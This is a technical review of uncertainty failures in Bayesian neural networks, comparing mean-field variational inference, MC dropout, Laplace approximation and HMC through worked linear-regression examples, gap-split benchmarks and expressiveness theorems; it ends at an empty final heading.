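# Exact Bayesian inference and the uncertainty failures of variational approximations: separating model limits from approximation limits

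## Bayesian prediction, its approximations and the two sources of failure

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights and therefore a single prediction for each input. Bayesian training keeps every set of weights that fits the data reasonably well and counts each in proportion to its plausibility. The spread of their predictions measures how uncertain the prediction remains given the data. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the 1990s. For networks of useful size, nobody can compute the distribution exactly, so practitioners approximate it. The resulting uncertainty estimates are sometimes badly wrong, and either the model or the approximation may be at fault.

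In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) fitted a network with one hidden layer of 50 units to noisy points from a sine wave, with inputs in two separated clusters. They used mean-field variational inference, a common approximation that treats all the weights as independent. The error bars were about as narrow in the gap between the clusters as at the data points. This result alone doesn't show whether the network and its prior imply such confidence or the approximation lost some of the uncertainty. So they also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that approaches the correct distribution, on the same kind of network. The HMC error bars stayed narrow at the data but widened in the gap, which showed that the approximation had caused the overconfidence there.

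### From prior to prediction

Write $\theta$ for all the weights and biases of the network and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. The prior $p(\theta)$ states which weight settings are plausible before any data arrive; most practitioners choose independent Gaussians centred on zero. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the observed outputs if $\theta$ were the true setting. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

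$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

Users rarely care about the weights as such. They want a prediction $y_*$ at a new input $x_*$, and the posterior predictive supplies it by averaging the network's outputs over the posterior:

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\theta.$$

Two kinds of uncertainty enter this average. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate them with the law of total variance:

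$$\mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta\mid\mathcal{D}}\big(\mathbb{E}[y_*\mid x_*,\theta]\big).$$

The first term is noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty), which would remain even if the right weights were known. The second is uncertainty about which function is right (epistemic uncertainty), which more data could reduce. Suppose the posterior puts half its probability on a function that outputs 1 at some input and half on a function that outputs 3, with a noise variance of 0.01. The prediction is then 2 with a variance of 1.01, nearly all of it epistemic. In the sine-wave experiment, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 everywhere, so the missing uncertainty in the gap was entirely epistemic.

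In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the split between noise and explainable variation a modelling convention, since a richer model may explain variation that a simpler one treats as noise. For example, a die roll is mostly predictable with a model that includes how the die leaves the hand, but a model without that information has to treat the roll as random.

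### Why networks need approximations

The denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$, known as the evidence, is the integral of likelihood times prior over all weight settings. The toy network above has only one input but 151 weights and biases, so trying ten values for each would take $10^{151}$ evaluations. The posterior also has many separate peaks because swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves the function unchanged. A peak with 50 distinct units therefore has about $3\times10^{64}$ copies. Even if $p(\mathcal{D})$ were known, the predictive integral would still be hard to compute because it runs over the same space.

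Variational inference turns the integral into an optimisation problem. The practitioner picks a family of simple distributions $q_\phi(\theta)$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi \,\|\, p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log q_\phi(\theta) - \log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\big],$$

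which is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The average runs over $q_\phi$, and this makes the measure lopsided. The divergence is large when $q_\phi$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none, whereas regions that $q_\phi$ leaves out add nothing directly. A narrow family therefore tends to settle inside the posterior and understate the spread of the weights.

As it stands, the divergence contains the unknown posterior. Substituting Bayes' rule gets around this, as the tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, because the log evidence splits into two parts:

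$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi\,\|\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\big).$$

The left side does not depend on $\phi$, so raising the ELBO (the evidence lower bound) lowers the divergence of $q_\phi$ from the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO's first term rewards fit to the data and its second penalises distance from the prior, and both can be estimated from samples of $q_\phi$. But because $\log p(\mathcal{D})$ is unknown, we cannot tell from the final ELBO how large the remaining divergence is, so training can converge on a poor approximation without our noticing.

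The mean-field Gaussian family is the usual choice:

$$q_\phi(\theta) = \prod_j \mathcal{N}(\theta_j;\,\mu_j,\sigma_j^2).$$

The approximation gives each weight its own mean and variance and no correlation with any other weight. For the toy network this takes 302 numbers, against 11,627 for a Gaussian with all correlations, and the gap grows with the square of the number of weights. Without correlations, the approximation cannot represent the fact that one weight must be smaller if another is larger. Such dependencies matter because many different weight settings fit the same data when a change in one weight cancels a change in another.

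MC dropout gets its randomness by switching off units at prediction time and treating the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. In matrix form, each pass through a layer uses

$$\widehat{W} = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-p),$$

where $W$ holds the trained weights and $p$ is the probability of dropping a unit. Researchers often interpret the method as variational inference, though its training objective is not strictly an ELBO.

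Two other methods serve as common baselines. The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is the single weight setting with the highest posterior density, so it represents no epistemic uncertainty. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. In *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) consider deep ensembles a strong baseline, but say they validly approximate the posterior only in special cases.

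### Model limits and approximation limits

A model limit is a failure present in the exact posterior predictive of the chosen model. It comes from the architecture, the prior or the likelihood, so better inference will not remove it. An approximation limit is a failure that the inference method introduces and that is absent from the exact posterior predictive.

Overconfidence in the gap between clusters of data can come from the model or from the approximation. If a straight line is fitted to the same two clusters by exact Bayesian inference, the variance of its height at input $x$ is a parabola in $x$ that opens upwards. With a weak prior and clusters of similar size, the lowest point of the parabola falls between the clusters. The exact posterior is therefore most certain in the gap, because a straight line that passes through both clusters has little freedom in the middle. If the true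 function is a sine wave, that certainty is misplaced, and a more flexible model is needed. The network with 50 hidden units was already flexible enough, so its overconfidence came from the approximation.

Among model limits, a wrong likelihood is usually a more persistent problem than a wrong prior. The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate in models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. The effect of a wrong likelihood remains. Modern networks do not fit this picture neatly, since they often grow along with their training sets and have more weights than data points. A posterior should be wide when there is little data, so width alone does not indicate a failure of the model or the approximation.

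Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, set two criteria for a good approximation. The approximating family must contain a distribution close to the posterior, and the method must select such a distribution. Closeness is judged only by the features of the predictions that matter for the task. If the family contains no good approximation, longer training and better optimisers cannot help. They prove that, for some one-hidden-layer networks, mean-field Gaussians and MC dropout have this limitation when representing uncertainty in gaps between the data. If the family contains a good approximation but training misses it, the cause is the objective or the optimiser. Starting the optimiser at a good approximation helps to tell which. When they did this with deeper networks, maximising the ELBO led away from the starting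 point, which suggests that the objective is at least partly responsible.

The distinction matters for proposals to build AI safety on Bayesian prediction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own in which a neural network approximates a Bayesian posterior predictive and can block an action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. If two explanations fit the evidence equally well and only one predicts harm, the exact average includes that prediction, but an overconfident approximation may leave it out. Scientist AI's posterior ranges over causal theories of the world rather than network weights, so findings about Bayesian neural networks apply only by analogy. The same two sources of error remain, however. A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*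 (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that the target posterior can be mistaken and that limited compute restricts how well the network approximates it.

### Two controlled changes

Finding the cause of a failure takes two experiments. The first replaces the approximation with a more accurate inference method and keeps the architecture, prior, likelihood and data the same. If the failure disappears, it was an approximation limit, but if it persists under inference that is accurate enough to trust, it was a model limit. The second experiment keeps the inference method fixed and changes one part of the model to find out which part is responsible.

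A crude approximation can apparently hide the effect of changing the model. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors under seven approximate methods on three image datasets. Changing the prior made little difference to the results, but changing the inference method made a large one. This does not show that priors are unimportant. Earlier work by Fortuin and others, which sampled the posterior with stochastic-gradient methods, found that heavy-tailed priors could improve predictions. Its supplementary tests with mean-field inference found little sensitivity to the prior. Experiments that change the model are therefore best run with the most accurate inference available.

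A better test score does not prove that an approximation is closer to the exact posterior, so test scores cannot replace the comparison with a more exact posterior. In the experiments in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025), variational inference gave better uncertainty overall than Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of sampling methods that includes HMC. The sampler may not have explored the posterior well, or errors in the approximation may have offset errors in the model.

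Comparisons also go wrong when something besides the method changes, such as the scale of the prior, which is easy to miss. In the expressiveness paper, Foong and colleagues point out that the common choice of a standard Gaussian prior on every weight gives a network with four hidden layers of 50 units a prior output standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin, for data scaled to be of order one. They instead make each weight's prior variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its layer. Two studies that both report "a Gaussian prior" may therefore concern very different models.

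Temperature is another. A cold posterior raises the posterior density to a power above one,

$$p_T(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto \big[p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}, \qquad T<1,$$

which makes it sharper than Bayes' rule prescribes. If one method runs at $T=1$ and its rival at a tuned temperature, they have different targets. Tuning can also disguise an approximation error as a model error. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show that a lower temperature can bring mean-field predictions closer to the exact ones even when the prior and likelihood are both correct.

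Data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training images, also interferes because it changes what counts as an observation in the likelihood. Cheng and colleagues therefore left it out. A weakness of their design is that they tuned the learning rate and batch size of each configuration for validation accuracy, and the most accurate settings may not give the best uncertainty estimates.

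### Three meanings of "exact"

The first experiment needs an exact or nearly exact posterior for comparison, but the literature uses "exact" loosely. HMC is exact in the limit of long sampling. Any real run is finite and may miss whole regions of the posterior, so its accuracy needs checking.

Other results are exact for a limiting or altered model. As a network's hidden layers grow wider, its prior approaches a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions for which regression has an exact solution. That solution is exact only for the infinitely wide network, and how well it approximates a network with 50 units has to be tested empirically. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, alter the prior instead. They restrict the inner layers to a finite set of parameter settings, 200,000 in their main experiments, which makes the posterior predictive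 a weighted sum of Gaussians that they can write down. This distribution often had several separate peaks, though they acknowledge that a continuous prior might fill in the space between them.

Finally, a few models have a posterior in closed form, with no limit and no substitution. Bayesian linear regression with a Gaussian prior of variance $1/\alpha$ on each weight and known noise variance $\sigma^2$ is the standard case. Its posterior is Gaussian, with covariance

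$$\Sigma = \Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \alpha I\Big)^{-1},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. Any difference between this posterior and a mean-field fit to the same model is the work of the approximation alone.

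## How an independence assumption misstates variance in a model with a known posterior

A straight-line fit is small enough to work by hand and can show both an approximation limit and a model limit. Take $f(x) = a + bx$, give the intercept $a$ and the slope $b$ independent standard normal priors, and let each observation equal $f(x)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The posterior over $(a,b)$ is then Gaussian, and the inverse of its covariance, known as the precision matrix, is

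$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \sum_n \begin{pmatrix}1 & x_n\\ x_n & x_n^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The observed outputs do not appear in it, so they affect the posterior mean but not the variances, which depend only on the inputs. All variances below are for $f(x)$ and exclude observation noise.

### The best mean-field fit

Let the exact posterior have mean $\mu$ and precision matrix $\Lambda$, and let the mean-field Gaussian $q$ have mean $m$ and a separate variance $s_j$ for each parameter. The usual KL divergence is then

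$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \tfrac12 (m-\mu)^\top\Lambda(m-\mu) + \tfrac12\sum_j\big(\Lambda_{jj}s_j - \log s_j\big) + \text{const}.$$

The first term reaches its minimum of zero at $m=\mu$, so the best approximation has exactly the right mean. The remaining terms involve one parameter at a time, because the covariance of $q$ has no off-diagonal entries to multiply those of $\Lambda$. Setting the derivative $\Lambda_{jj} - 1/s_j$ to zero gives

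$$s_j = \frac{1}{\Lambda_{jj}}.$$

*Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models* (Turner and Sahani, 2011) gives an early statement of this solution. The correct variance of parameter $j$ is the diagonal entry of the inverse matrix, $(\Lambda^{-1})_{jj}$, which is never smaller than $1/\Lambda_{jj}$. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) gives a statistical reason. The variance that parameter $j$ would still have if we knew all the other parameters is $1/\Lambda_{jj}$. Its full variance also includes the uncertainty that comes from not knowing them, which the mean-field fit omits.

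### Inputs 1, 2 and 3: an approximation limit

With observations at 1, 2 and 3, the precision matrix and its inverse are

$$\Lambda = \begin{pmatrix}4&6\\6&15\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.625&-0.25\\-0.25&0.167\end{pmatrix}.$$

The exact variances of $a$ and $b$ are 0.625 and 0.167. The mean-field variances are $1/4 = 0.25$ and $1/15 = 0.067$, both 40% of the exact values. For the intercept, the missing 0.375 is exactly the variance that comes from not knowing the slope.

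It would be natural to expect predictions that are too confident everywhere, but the variance of $f(x)$ also depends on how $a$ and $b$ vary together:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{exact}} = 0.625 - 0.5x + 0.167x^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{MF}} = 0.25 + 0.067x^2.$$

| Input $x$ | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.292 | 0.517 |
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.517 |
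| 3 | 0.625 | 0.850 |
| 6 | 3.625 | 2.650 |

The mean-field approximation overstates the variance at all three observed inputs and understates it at the others in the table. The two curves cross at about 0.92 and 4.08. At $x=2$, the separate contributions of intercept and slope to the exact posterior variance add up to 1.292, and their negative covariance subtracts 1.0, because a line with a higher intercept must have a lower slope to pass through the same data. At $x=-2$, the same covariance adds 1.0, because changing the slope of a line through the data moves it most at inputs far from them. The mean-field approximation reduces 1.292 to 0.517 at both inputs and has no covariance term. Its 95% interval for $f(-2)$ therefore contains only about 65% of the exact posterior probability, the kind of error that coverage tests are meant to detect. It also gives $-2$ and $2$ the same variance, which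 matters when choosing where to measure next.

The prior, the likelihood and the data are the same for both columns of the table, so this is a pure approximation limit. Even the way we write the line matters. Describe it by its height at $x=2$ and its slope, and convert the prior so that the model stays exactly the same. The precision matrix becomes

$$\Lambda' = \begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-2&7\end{pmatrix}.$$

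The mean-field variance is now $0.25 + (x-2)^2/7$. It is 0.25 at $x=2$ and 2.536 at $x=-2$, both close to the exact values. The errors at these two inputs have changed direction, so the variance is now slightly too small at $x=2$ and slightly too large at $x=-2$. It is still too large at $x=1$ (0.393 against an exact 0.292) and too small at $x=6$ (2.536 against 3.625). An independence assumption thus applies to a particular set of coordinates, which for a neural network are usually the individual weights.

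### Inputs −1 and 1: a model limit

Now suppose that the only observations are at $-1$ and $1$. The off-diagonal terms cancel, and the precision matrix is 3 times the identity. The exact posterior already treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, so the mean-field family contains it and the best fit reproduces it. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \frac{1+x^2}{3},$$

which is 0.667 at the two observed inputs and 0.333 halfway between them. As with the line through two clusters described earlier, the exact posterior is most certain in the gap. To see how misplaced that certainty can be, suppose the truth is $3x^2$ and both observations happen to equal 3. The posterior then puts $f(0)$ at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.58, about 3.5 standard deviations from the true value of 0. With 50 such observations at each input, the estimate would be 2.97 and the truth about 30 standard deviations away.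 Better inference cannot help, because no distribution over straight lines can have a higher variance between two points than at both of them.

The mean-field curve for the first dataset and the exact curve for the second are both parabolas with their lowest point at $x=0$, where there is no observation. A user who saw only these curves could not tell which one came from a faulty approximation. Computing the exact posterior for the first dataset shows that its mean-field curve is wrong, because the exact curve has its lowest point at $x=1.5$, among the observations.

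### Why the variance is too high at the data

The excess variance at inputs 1, 2 and 3 is an instance of a general result. Odgers and colleagues prove that in Bayesian linear regression with prior variance $1/\alpha$ on every weight and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the mean-field variance averaged over the $N$ training inputs is never below the exact average. If $\Sigma$ is the exact covariance and $S$ the mean-field one, then

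$$\frac1N\sum_{n}\big(\mathrm{Var}_{\text{MF}}[f(x_n)] - \mathrm{Var}_{\text{exact}}[f(x_n)]\big) = \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{N}\big(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma - \mathrm{tr}\,S\big).$$

The bracketed term on the right is the total variance that the approximation removes from the parameters. In the first example it is 0.475. Dividing by 3 gives 0.158, the difference between the average variances of 0.561 and 0.403. So, for a given prior, noise level and number of observations, the more the approximation understates uncertainty about the parameters, the more it overstates uncertainty about predictions at the training inputs.

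Because $\Lambda_{jj}s_j=1$ for every parameter, $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda S)$ equals the number of parameters, and so does $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda\Sigma)$. The precision matrix $\Lambda$ is the sum of a prior term and a data term, so each trace splits into the same two parts. If the prior part is smaller for the mean-field fit than for the exact posterior, the data part must be larger, and the data part is proportional to the average variance at the training inputs.

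The ratio of mean-field variance to exact variance, averaged over the principal axes of the exact posterior, is always one. In the first example the ratios are 1.70 and 0.30. With many parameters, understated variance along many axes can therefore require a very large overstatement along a few others, and those few can be the axes that matter for the data.

In an extreme case, all the inputs point along the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$ in a space of $P$ features, the prior and noise variances are 1, and the squared input lengths sum to 99. At a test input of length 1 in the same direction, the exact variance is $1/100$ for every $P$. The mean-field variance is $1/(1+99/P)$, which is 0.020 for two features and 0.91 for 1,024. With 1,024 features, the mean-field variance is therefore barely below the prior variance of 1 in the only direction with data, because each weight on its own receives only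 a small share of the information. This growth with $P$ depends on keeping the input lengths fixed as features are added. If each feature kept its size instead, the mean-field variance of each weight would not change with $P$.

Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted a curve with 16 and then 1,024 fixed basis functions. The exact predictions were very similar in both cases, but the mean-field variance was close to the exact one with 16 functions and far too large with 1,024. They also trained two small neural networks, with widths 16 and 512, and the wider network had much larger error bars on the same data. This fits the theory, but without an exact posterior for the networks, they could not tell how much of the increase was error.

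Rescaling the approximation by a single temperature cannot correct both variances that are too large and variances that are too small. In the first example, a temperature of 0.56 corrects the variance at $x=2$, but at $x=-2$, where the exact variance is 2.292, it lowers the approximate variance from 0.517 to 0.292. Correcting the variance at $x=-2$ would take a temperature of about 4.4. On real regression datasets with 500 basis functions, the temperature that best matched the exact predictions was below 1 for inputs like the training data. It was always higher for shifted inputs, and often above 1.

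### A small divergence can hide large errors in variance

Entropy measures the overall spread of a joint distribution in a single number. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, show that two effects of the independence assumption pull it in opposite directions. Smaller variances lower the entropy, whereas ignoring correlations raises it. If $C$ is the exact correlation matrix, the entropy lost is

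$$H(p)-H(q) = \tfrac12\sum_j\log\frac{\Sigma_{jj}}{s_j} - \tfrac12\log\frac{1}{|C|}.$$

For inputs 1, 2 and 3, the two terms are 0.916 and 0.458, so the loss is 0.458. For a Gaussian posterior, this loss also equals the KL divergence that remains at the optimum.

The two effects can nearly cancel. Suppose that every pair of parameters has correlation 0.9. As the number of parameters grows, the divergence per parameter tends to zero, yet every mean-field variance tends to one tenth of the correct value. A small remaining divergence per weight would therefore not show that the variances are accurate, even if we could measure it. Turner and Sahani reported a similar problem in time-series models, where the apparent uncertainty can be smallest when the approximation is poorest. The same happens with the straight line. When its two parameters have correlation $\rho$, the mean-field variances are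 $1-\rho^2$ times the exact ones, so they approach zero as the correlation that the approximation ignores becomes perfect.

Changing the divergence changes which quantities the approximation gets wrong. Margossian and colleagues prove that if the exact covariance is not diagonal, a factorised approximation can match at most one of three quantities: the variances of the individual parameters, the diagonal entries of the precision matrix, or the determinant of the covariance. The usual divergence matches the precisions when the posterior is Gaussian. The reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, matches the variances, but it requires averages over the posterior that nobody can compute directly.

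Even with the right variances for $a$ and $b$, the predictions in the first example would be wrong. The variance of $f$ would be 1.292 at both $x=2$ and $x=-2$, which is more than four times too large at the data and too small far from them. No other choice of variances would be right in both places, because a diagonal covariance always gives $f$ the same variance at $x$ and $-x$.

### Posteriors that are not Gaussian

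The theorem about the three quantities carries over in full, since its proof uses only the covariance matrices, but the accuracy of the mean depends on the posterior's shape. *Variational Inference in Location-Scale Families* (Margossian and Saul, 2024) shows that the approximation recovers the exact mean if the posterior is symmetric about a point and its log density is concave, even when the approximation leaves out strong correlations in the posterior. In a logistic regression with no observations or with 128, the posterior was symmetric or nearly so, and the variational mean matched the mean from long sampling runs. With four observations, the posterior was lopsided and the two means differed. The posterior of a neural network generally has many peaks, so its log density is not concave and the guarantee does not apply.

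An independence assumption can make some parameter variances too large, even when it makes them too small on average. Margossian and Saul found this when they tested five posteriors from applied statistics and a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians. The variances were too small on average in all six cases, but some individual variances were too large. On the mixture, the approximation fit only one of the two peaks, and this kind of error can be arbitrarily large because the peaks can be any distance apart. The approximation can also overestimate entropy for a mixture of Gaussians that largely overlap, although it usually underestimates it.

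Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, prove that under standard conditions the mean-field posterior becomes normal as observations accumulate, and its precision matrix has the same diagonal as the exact posterior's, so the Gaussian formula applies again. Both posteriors narrow to the same point, so the difference between their predictions vanishes, while the error from a wrong model remains. When the model is wrong, exact credible intervals may be too narrow or too wide, so a mean-field interval that is narrower than the exact one may still cover the truth often enough. These results assume a single best parameter setting, but a neural network with interchangeable hidden units has many.

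## Missing uncertainty between data clusters in networks with one hidden layer

With independent parameters, a straight line has its lowest variance at $x=0$ wherever the data lie. Neural networks with one hidden layer can fit curves, but independent weights can still remove most of the uncertainty that belongs in a gap between clusters of data. Foong and colleagues found this experimentally in 2019 and proved a version of it in 2020 for the most common type of hidden unit.

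### Keeping the correlations

In their 2019 sine-wave experiment, which used tanh units, Foong and colleagues also tested two approximations that keep correlations between weights. One of these, full-covariance variational inference, fits a Gaussian with all correlations by maximising the ELBO. Its error bars widened in the gap between the data clusters but were slightly too wide at the data.

The linearised Laplace approximation is much older and starts from the MAP estimate $\hat\theta$. It centres a Gaussian there, with a covariance $\Sigma$ that matches the curvature of the log posterior, and replaces the network by its linear approximation around $\hat\theta$. The variance of the output is then

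$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] \approx g(x)^\top \Sigma\, g(x), \qquad g(x) = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\big|_{\theta=\hat\theta}.$$

This gave narrow error bars at the data and wide ones in the gap, as HMC did. But correlations alone were not enough. When Foong and colleagues sampled weights from the same Gaussian without linearising the network, the fit was so poor that the error bars filled the plot.

They then trained three networks on the same data, using rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\psi(a)=\max(0,a)$. The first network had a mean-field distribution over all its weights. The second and third had fixed input weights. The second used a mean-field distribution over the output weights, while the third used exact Bayesian linear regression, which keeps the correlations between them. Only the third became more uncertain in the gap, even though it had no uncertainty about its input weights.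 This suggests that the main problem is treating the output weights as independent.

### Gaps in real datasets

Standard regression benchmarks choose their test points at random, so most test points have training points all around them. Foong and colleagues built "gap splits" to remove this advantage. For each input variable in turn, they sorted the data by that variable, held out the middle third for testing and trained on the rest. They scored each method by the average log density it gave to the true test outputs, where higher is better. On most of the nine datasets, the choice of method made little difference in the gaps. The exceptions were *energy* and *naval*, shown here for one hidden layer of 50 tanh units:

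| Method | Energy, random split | Energy, gap split | Naval, random split | Naval, gap split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | −1.12 | −104.5 | 5.48 | −260.3 |
| Mean-field | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385.3 |
| Full-covariance | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |

If the predictions were Gaussian, the mean-field score on the *naval* gaps would correspond to a typical error of nearly 30 predicted standard deviations. Mean-field inference did about as badly as MAP, which has no epistemic uncertainty, so the mean-field error bars gave almost no protection against overconfidence. The *energy* figures are less certain, because the standard errors for MAP and mean-field inference are around 60.

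These results show that mean-field predictions can be badly overconfident in practice. We can't tell whether the approximation causes this, because the comparison had no HMC run and the methods also differed in how they set the prior scale and learned the noise level.

Later results suggest that the size of the gap, or some other detail of the set-up, matters a lot. In *ELBOing Stein*, Rønning, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) held out only the middle 10% of each variable, and mean-field inference scored almost the same on the *naval* gaps as on random splits. Their reference method, the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a self-tuning form of HMC, did far worse. Its average negative log density, where lower is better, rose from −3.2 to about 1,095 on the *naval* gaps. It also scored poorly on the *wine* dataset, even on random splits. They note that NUTS converges much more slowly than variational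 methods, so these scores could reflect unfinished sampling as easily as a poor exact posterior.

### The two theorems

In 2020, Foong and colleagues proved limits on what mean-field Gaussians and MC dropout can represent. Both results apply to a fully connected network $f$ that has one hidden layer with any number of ReLU units.

**Theorem 1 (mean-field Gaussian).** Let all the weights and biases have independent Gaussian distributions. Let $r$ be a point on the line segment between inputs $p$ and $q$, and suppose that one of these conditions holds:

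- the segment contains the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than both $p$ and $q$;
- the segment is perpendicular to a plane $x_d=0$ and crosses it, and $r$ is closer to that plane than both $p$ and $q$.

Then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

**Theorem 2 (MC dropout).** If the network has an MC dropout distribution that never drops the inputs, then $\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]$ is a convex function of $x$.

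If the variance is convex, its value at any point on a segment is at most the larger of its values at the two ends. Theorem 1 gives a looser bound. If the variance is the same at $p$ and $q$, it can be up to twice as large between them, which corresponds to a standard deviation 1.41 times as large. The theorem therefore rules out high uncertainty in the gap only when the network is confident at both ends. A mean-field network can be very uncertain in the gap if it is also very uncertain at one of the clusters.

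Whether the bound applies also depends on where the gap is. With a one-dimensional input and endpoints $p=-1$ and $q=3$, the bound covers only the points between −1 and 1. It doesn't cover a gap between clusters at 1 and 3, because the origin lies outside that gap. With several inputs, the general version of the theorem requires all coordinates that change along the line to pass through zero at the same point, and most lines fail this condition.

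Foong and colleagues also derive a weaker bound for any box centred on the origin. The variance anywhere in the box is at most the sum of the variances at its corners. A box has four corners in two dimensions but 16,384 with the 14 inputs of the *naval* data, where the bound therefore constrains the variance very little.

### How independence limits the variance

Let $\theta_{\text{in}}$ be the weights and biases of the first layer, $a_i(x)$ the input to hidden unit $i$, $w_i$ its output weight and $b$ the output bias. The law of total variance splits the variance of the output into two terms:

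$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}[f(x)\mid\theta_{\text{in}}]\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid\theta_{\text{in}}]\big].$$

Once the first layer is fixed, the output is a weighted sum of fixed numbers. The output weights are independent, so their variances simply add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)\mid\theta_{\text{in}}] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b].$$

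Each $\psi(a_i(x))^2$ is zero where the unit is off and grows quadratically where it is on, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex. MC dropout without input dropout has a fixed first layer, so the second term of the split is zero and Theorem 2 follows.

For a mean-field Gaussian, the first term is an average of convex functions and is still convex. The second term becomes

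$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}[w_i]^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\psi(a_i(x))],$$

because the hidden units are independent of one another. With a single input, $a_i = u_i x + v_i$ has variance $\sigma_u^2x^2+\sigma_v^2$, which is smallest at $x=0$. The origin has a special role in Theorem 1 because the weight $u_i$ and the bias $v_i$ are independent. If they were correlated, the minimum could lie elsewhere.

The variance of $\psi(a_i)$ is not convex, but Foong, Burt and colleagues (2021) describe its shape as half a bowl in *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, a set of talk slides. For a right-facing unit, whose average input increases with $x$, the variance grows to the right of zero and is no larger at $-x$ than at $x$ for $x>0$. A left-facing unit has the mirror image. Take a point $r$ between $p<0$ and $q>0$ that is closer to zero than either. The right-facing units contribute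 no more variance at $r$ than at $q$, and the left-facing units no more than at $p$. The convex part at $r$ is no larger than the larger of its values at $p$ and $q$. Adding the three parts gives the bound.

Correlated output weights can produce uncertainty between data clusters, because negative covariances can cancel variance at the data and leave it in the gap. For example, a network with three fixed hidden units, $\psi(x+1)$, $\psi(x)$ and $\psi(x-1)$, can have output weights $z$, $-2z$ and $z$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable. The output is then $z$ times a triangle with height 1 at $x=0$ and height 0 at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, so its variance is 1 in the middle and 0 at both ends. If the output weights had the same variances (1, 4 and 1) but were independent, the output variance would be 0 at $x=-1$, 1 at $x=0$ and 8 at $x=1$. In the correlated version, a covariance term of −8 cancels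 the 8 at $x=1$.

A real posterior needs similar cancellation. The 2019 paper considers a network with two ReLU units and data at only two inputs. The function can change slope at many places between these inputs and still fit the data at both. But if a change in one bias moves the place where the slope changes, the other weights have to compensate, or the function misses the data on the far side. An approximation without correlations between the parameters cannot represent this compensation, so it either fits the data poorly or loses the uncertainty between the inputs.

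### Fitting the variance directly

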